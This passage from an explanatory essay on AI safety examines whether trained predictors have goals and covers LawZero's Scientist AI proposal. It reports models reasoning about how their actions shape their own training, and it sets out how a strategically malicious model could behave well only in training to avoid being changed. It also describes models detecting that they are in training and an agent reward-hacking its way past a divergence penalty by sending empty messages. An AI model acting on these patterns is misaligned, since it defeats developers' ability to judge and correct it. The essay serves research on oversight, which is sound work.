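But one experiment is hard to explain if the model is a pure predictor. In a user's message, a coin flip decided whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get a dice problem (heads) or a request to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the fine-tuned model was more likely to write the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two results about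 equal probability.

The outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on what the Assistant would like to do next, so a preference has affected what should have been a forecast. Marks and colleagues point out that the language model may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, that it may expect stories to go the Assistant's way, or that the Assistant's traits may influence everything it writes. The result doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but it is evidence against treating the fine-tuned model as a predictor that has merely learned more about one character.

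A further difficulty arises if the model takes its own training into account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3 that they reviewed for the safety organisation Apollo Research. The model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models, although nothing in the tests mentioned training. For example, it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely in future, and it factored this into its decision. They call this *update-aware reasoning*. OpenAI describes the same behaviour in an internal model that sometimes asked, during reinforcement learning, for its outputs to be left out of training.

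Actions chosen for their effect on training are poor evidence of character. Suppose the Assistant is well-meaning with probability 99%, malicious and careless with probability 0.5%, and malicious and strategic with probability 0.5%. The careless character behaves well half the time, while the strategic one always behaves well in training to avoid being changed. After ten good answers, the probability of the careless character has fallen to about 0.0005%, but that of the strategic one is still about 0.5%, and another thousand good answers wouldn't reduce it. The strategic character is as likely as the well-meaning one to give good answers in training, so neither a developer nor the training process can use those answers to distinguish them.

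GLM-5.3 is not known to be such a character. In Højmark and Newman's examples, it seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning, during reinforcement learning, about the training environment and what it rewards. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning *metagaming* and found that it could make it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

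For now, the written reasoning is better evidence than the actions, because it includes the model's reasons for behaving well. If a later model reasoned the same way without writing it down, its developers would see only the good behaviour. To learn more about its character, they would need to observe it when it believes its actions won't affect its training, or find the reasons for its choices in its internal states.

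## Predictors designed to be Bayesian and to have no goals

One response to the difficulty of finding out a trained model's goals is to build a model that has none. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern deep learning, thinks a good enough Bayesian predictor would have no goals. This reverses the question so far, which was whether signs of Bayesian reasoning reveal a system's goals.

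### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called the *Scientist AI*, which has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what and gives each one a probability. An *inference machine*, a neural network, answers questions by approximating the posterior predictive distribution, with whole theories in place of coin biases. The prior favours short theories, halving a theory's prior probability for each extra bit in its description.

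Suppose two equally short theories explain a drug trial equally well. Under the first, the drug is harmless, and under the second, it damages the liver in 4% of patients. A Bayesian predictor weights the theories equally and puts a patient's risk of liver damage at 2%. A network trained in the usual way could settle on the first theory and answer zero, because that theory fits the data just as well. Bengio and colleagues want the Bayesian predictor's caution partly for a *guardrail*, in which the Scientist AI estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and a program blocks the action if that probability is too high.

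The training data also differ from a chatbot's. If the drug's manufacturer writes that it is safe, the data record only that the manufacturer wrote this. Whether the drug is safe is a hidden variable for the network to estimate. LawZero, the organisation Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025 to build the system, calls this *contextualization* in *The Case for Scientist AI*. It argues that a predictor trained this way never learns to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving patterns in human writing. That claim seems too strong. Contextualization gives the network no reason to write like a dishonest manufacturer, but to predict what one would write, the network still needs the goal-modelling machinery that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

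Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but have no preferences, and it can affect the world only by stating probabilities. Its training objective has a single optimum, at which every question has one correct answer, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effects that answer would have.

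Their definition of a preference is slightly odd. They say a classifier trained on log loss has no goal, but one trained with double weight on one category prefers that category. If two categories are equally common, doubling the weight on one raises the classifier's forecast for it from 1/2 to 2/3. But a classifier that believed that category was twice as common as the other would give the same forecast, just as Cleo's beliefs and Dan's fines led to the same dives.

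We should also distinguish the claim that a predictor represents no goal from the claim that it produces no goal-directed behaviour when someone uses it. The first can be true when the second is false, just as a street map has no destination of its own but can help a burglar reach a house.

### What exists so far

LawZero is still building the Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as under construction. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried the methods it relies on only with short theories in narrow domains.

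The main advance since then is the formal safety argument for the predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports no experiments, and it specifies what contextualization must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it.

LawZero has also run an experiment on ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed a model's activations while it read one sentence, either by switching some of them off (called *dropout*, a technique used in training) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish dropout from noise. LawZero suggests that such cues might let a model detect that it is in training, whatever the data. This would matter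 for any safety argument based on training loss, because a predictor that could distinguish training from use might answer accurately only in training. The experiment did not test whether models would behave differently because of the disturbance.

### What follows at the exact optimum

The claim that a Bayesian predictor has no room for preferences is strongest if training succeeds perfectly. Log loss favours the posterior predictive distribution, and the Scientist AI's objective is also supposed to have the posterior as its only minimum. Two networks that reach this minimum give the same answer to every question, so neither can adjust its answers to bring about an outcome it prefers.

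Bengio and colleagues make this more precise with a property they call *consequence-invariance*. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next year, and a great deal depends on the result. If we swapped heads and tails, along with everything that would follow from each, and this left the past and the prior unchanged, the predictor's answers should also stay the same, except that each would now apply to the other future. A predictor would fail this test if it overstated the chance of heads because of what heads would lead to. The researchers prove that the exact posterior passes.

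This still doesn't prove that the network has no represented goal. Suppose a network calculates the posterior, then searches for the answer with the lowest expected log loss. If we altered the part that stores the loss, its answers would change, so it has a represented goal of scoring well. But it gives the same answers as a network that just reports the posterior. The argument therefore shows that no hidden goal can change the answers at the exact optimum, which is nearly as useful as showing that there is no goal.

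Even for these predictors, the objective allows any answer to a question that assumes something impossible, because the probability is zero divided by zero. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to screen out inconsistent questions. The prior and the data must also be neutral, since somebody who could choose them freely could produce a posterior that led its users towards a particular outcome. The 2026 argument assumes that nobody has done this.

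### What survives approximation

No real network will reach the exact optimum, and networks with nearly equal loss can differ in important ways. Suppose the correct answer to each of a million questions is 50%. One network answers 50.9% every time. Another answers correctly except on 100 questions about whether an action is dangerous, where it answers 1%. Both have an average log loss about 0.00016 above the minimum. The first network is harmless, but the second could let through 100 dangerous actions. Its errors might come from a hidden aim or a blind spot, and we couldn't tell which from the loss.

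Bengio and colleagues accept that such networks exist and argue that training is unlikely to produce one. They group networks by loss and call a network dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the odds of some specified harm above a chosen limit. They then prove that

P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of networks with random weights, before training, that are dangerous at any level of loss. C is the most that training can multiply this share by. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

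The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before serious harm occurs. If 1% of networks at a given loss make any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000.

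They say this number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the share could be vastly larger. A network that had learned the single rule "this chatbot's replies are safe" would make all 10,000 mistakes at once. If one network in a million had such a rule, R would be at least one in a million. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misbehave on many subjects by strengthening a single feature, so one internal change can coordinate many errors. GPT-4o had learned to imitate people, which the Scientist AI is designed not to do, but a network can have a blind spot without imitating people.

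The case for a small C is more convincing. The training process never rewards a network for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it gives dangerous networks no direct advantage over others with the same loss. Mingard's finding that ordinary training tends to arrive at the same behaviours as random sampling of weights also lends some support to a small C. Still, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

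The theorem covers harmful networks whether or not they have aims, so a small enough bound would limit harmful behaviour in one kind of use but wouldn't show that the network has no represented goal. For readers who doubt the assumption about C, Bengio and colleagues argue more simply that with enough computation the network approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as it. But even the exact posterior might not be safe enough. If a guardrail approves 5,000 answers and each raises the odds of a disaster by 0.1%, together they multiply the odds by about 150. The researchers therefore have to assume, or check separately, that the total risk stays acceptable.

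### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can influence the world when people believe its predictions. Suppose Mona edits a newspaper and asks a predictor how likely a local bank is to fail this week. If she prints a low figure, savers stay calm and the chance is 2%. If she prints a high one, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Both 2% and 95% would be accurate once printed, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which answer the predictor gives.

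The 2025 proposal addresses this problem by having the predictor estimate what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This gives a single answer, but that answer may be wrong once people see it. For example, if the chance of a traffic jam is 90% without a published forecast, publishing that figure could lead enough drivers to stay home that the chance falls to 10%.

The 2026 paper treats publication as an action with effects of its own. A program outside the network, called the *scaffold*, looks for a forecast q that stays correct after publication:

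q = P(event | we publish q)

If there are several, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. If there are none, it can choose the figure that comes closest. Mona's newspaper would therefore print 2%. This is a sensible solution, but the system as a whole has steered events towards the bank's survival. Because the preference is in the scaffold instead of the network, the *predictor* can still be described as having no goal, but its use does produce goal-directed behaviour.

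Another of Bengio and colleagues' examples, slightly adapted, shows why training must not depend on what happens after a prediction is published. A counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one each minute. Its chance of moving up equals the probability the predictor announces, if that is between 25% and 75%. One predictor always announces 50%. Another announces 75% when the counter is below 5 and 25% otherwise, which keeps the counter close to 5. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the one that steers the counter has the lower log loss, 0.56 against 0.69, because it makes the counter more predictable. A developer who compared the two in use and kept the more accurate one would have unintentionally selected for steering.

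Consequence-invariance excludes the predictor that steers towards 5. Up and down are mirror images here, so a predictor that brings the counter to 5 would also have to bring it to −5, and it can't do both. But consequence-invariance allows a predictor that steers towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. A fixed list of announcements is enough to steer the counter, so a predictor can steer it towards a number without representing that number.

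### Building an agent out of questions

A predictor that can model agents can also be used to find out what an agent would do. Suppose Nils wants to steal from bank accounts. He writes a program that lists some possible next steps and queries the predictor for how likely a skilled thief would be to take each one. The program carries out the likeliest step, adds the result to the query and repeats the process. The program and predictor together behave like a thief, even though only the program keeps any memory between queries.

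If Nils replaced "thief" with "auditor" in the question, the same loop would pursue different outcomes. The represented goal is therefore in the question, and the predictor may have none. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident. They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger. This could work for a service a company controls, but if Nils had his own copy of the network, he could leave out the check. They say technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

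The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls. That seems right, because even a proof that the predictor had no represented goal wouldn't stop Nils.

### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

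Developers might also use a Bayesian predictor to restrain an agent. They could train the predictor to imitate people they trust, then train the agent on reward with a penalty for departing from the predictor, as in the fine-tuning formula. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can fail *because* the predictor is Bayesian.

An agent can stay close to an imitator of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose Olga has passed up all 998 chances she has had to read her colleagues' private letters. An imitator that starts with a uniform prior over her chance of reading one will assign a probability of 1/1,000 to her doing so at the next opportunity, by the same formula as for coin tosses. An agent that is certain to read the letter then has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator of only about 10 bits, but its divergence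 from Olga is infinite if she would never read one.

New situations make this worse. One hypothesis is that Olga behaves normally until the office first closes for snow, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Until that closure, this fits her record exactly as well as the hypothesis that she always behaves normally, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other. If the snow hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, its probability is about a millionth of the normal one's. An agent can then wait for the closure and switch to seeking reward for a total penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. They also prove that simple, unprecedented events keep occurring, so more data makes the penalty safer only extremely slowly.

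The 2025 proposal argues that hidden agendas are unlikely to dominate the posterior, because they take extra bits to describe. This is reasonable if we only want forecasts, since a hypothesis with a millionth of the posterior weight hardly affects an average. It is less reassuring when an optimiser is searching for behaviour to which the imitator still assigns some probability.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and each counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first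 few empty messages, because after those the original model also assigned high probability to more of them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared this agent's conversations with the original model's, it chose the original model's 89% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can use a small budget to switch to a simple pattern that few teachers would follow. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian and silence isn't a catastrophe. In both the experiment and the theorem, the imitator needs no goal of its own, because the agent gets its goal from the reward. The argument is therefore about behaviour in use and leaves open whether a Bayesian predictor has represented goals.

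Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about Olga that is still plausible enough, and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the chance that she reads a letter is 3%, 1% and zero under three hypotheses, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities may then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis about Olga is among those it keeps, an agent within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of Olga. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model.

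The Scientist AI's guardrail is less exposed to this problem because its uncertainty counts against an action. If the posterior gives a 1% chance that an action is disastrous, a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% blocks it. By contrast, an agent can take the same action with a penalty of less than 7 bits if an imitator gives a 1% chance that Olga would take it.
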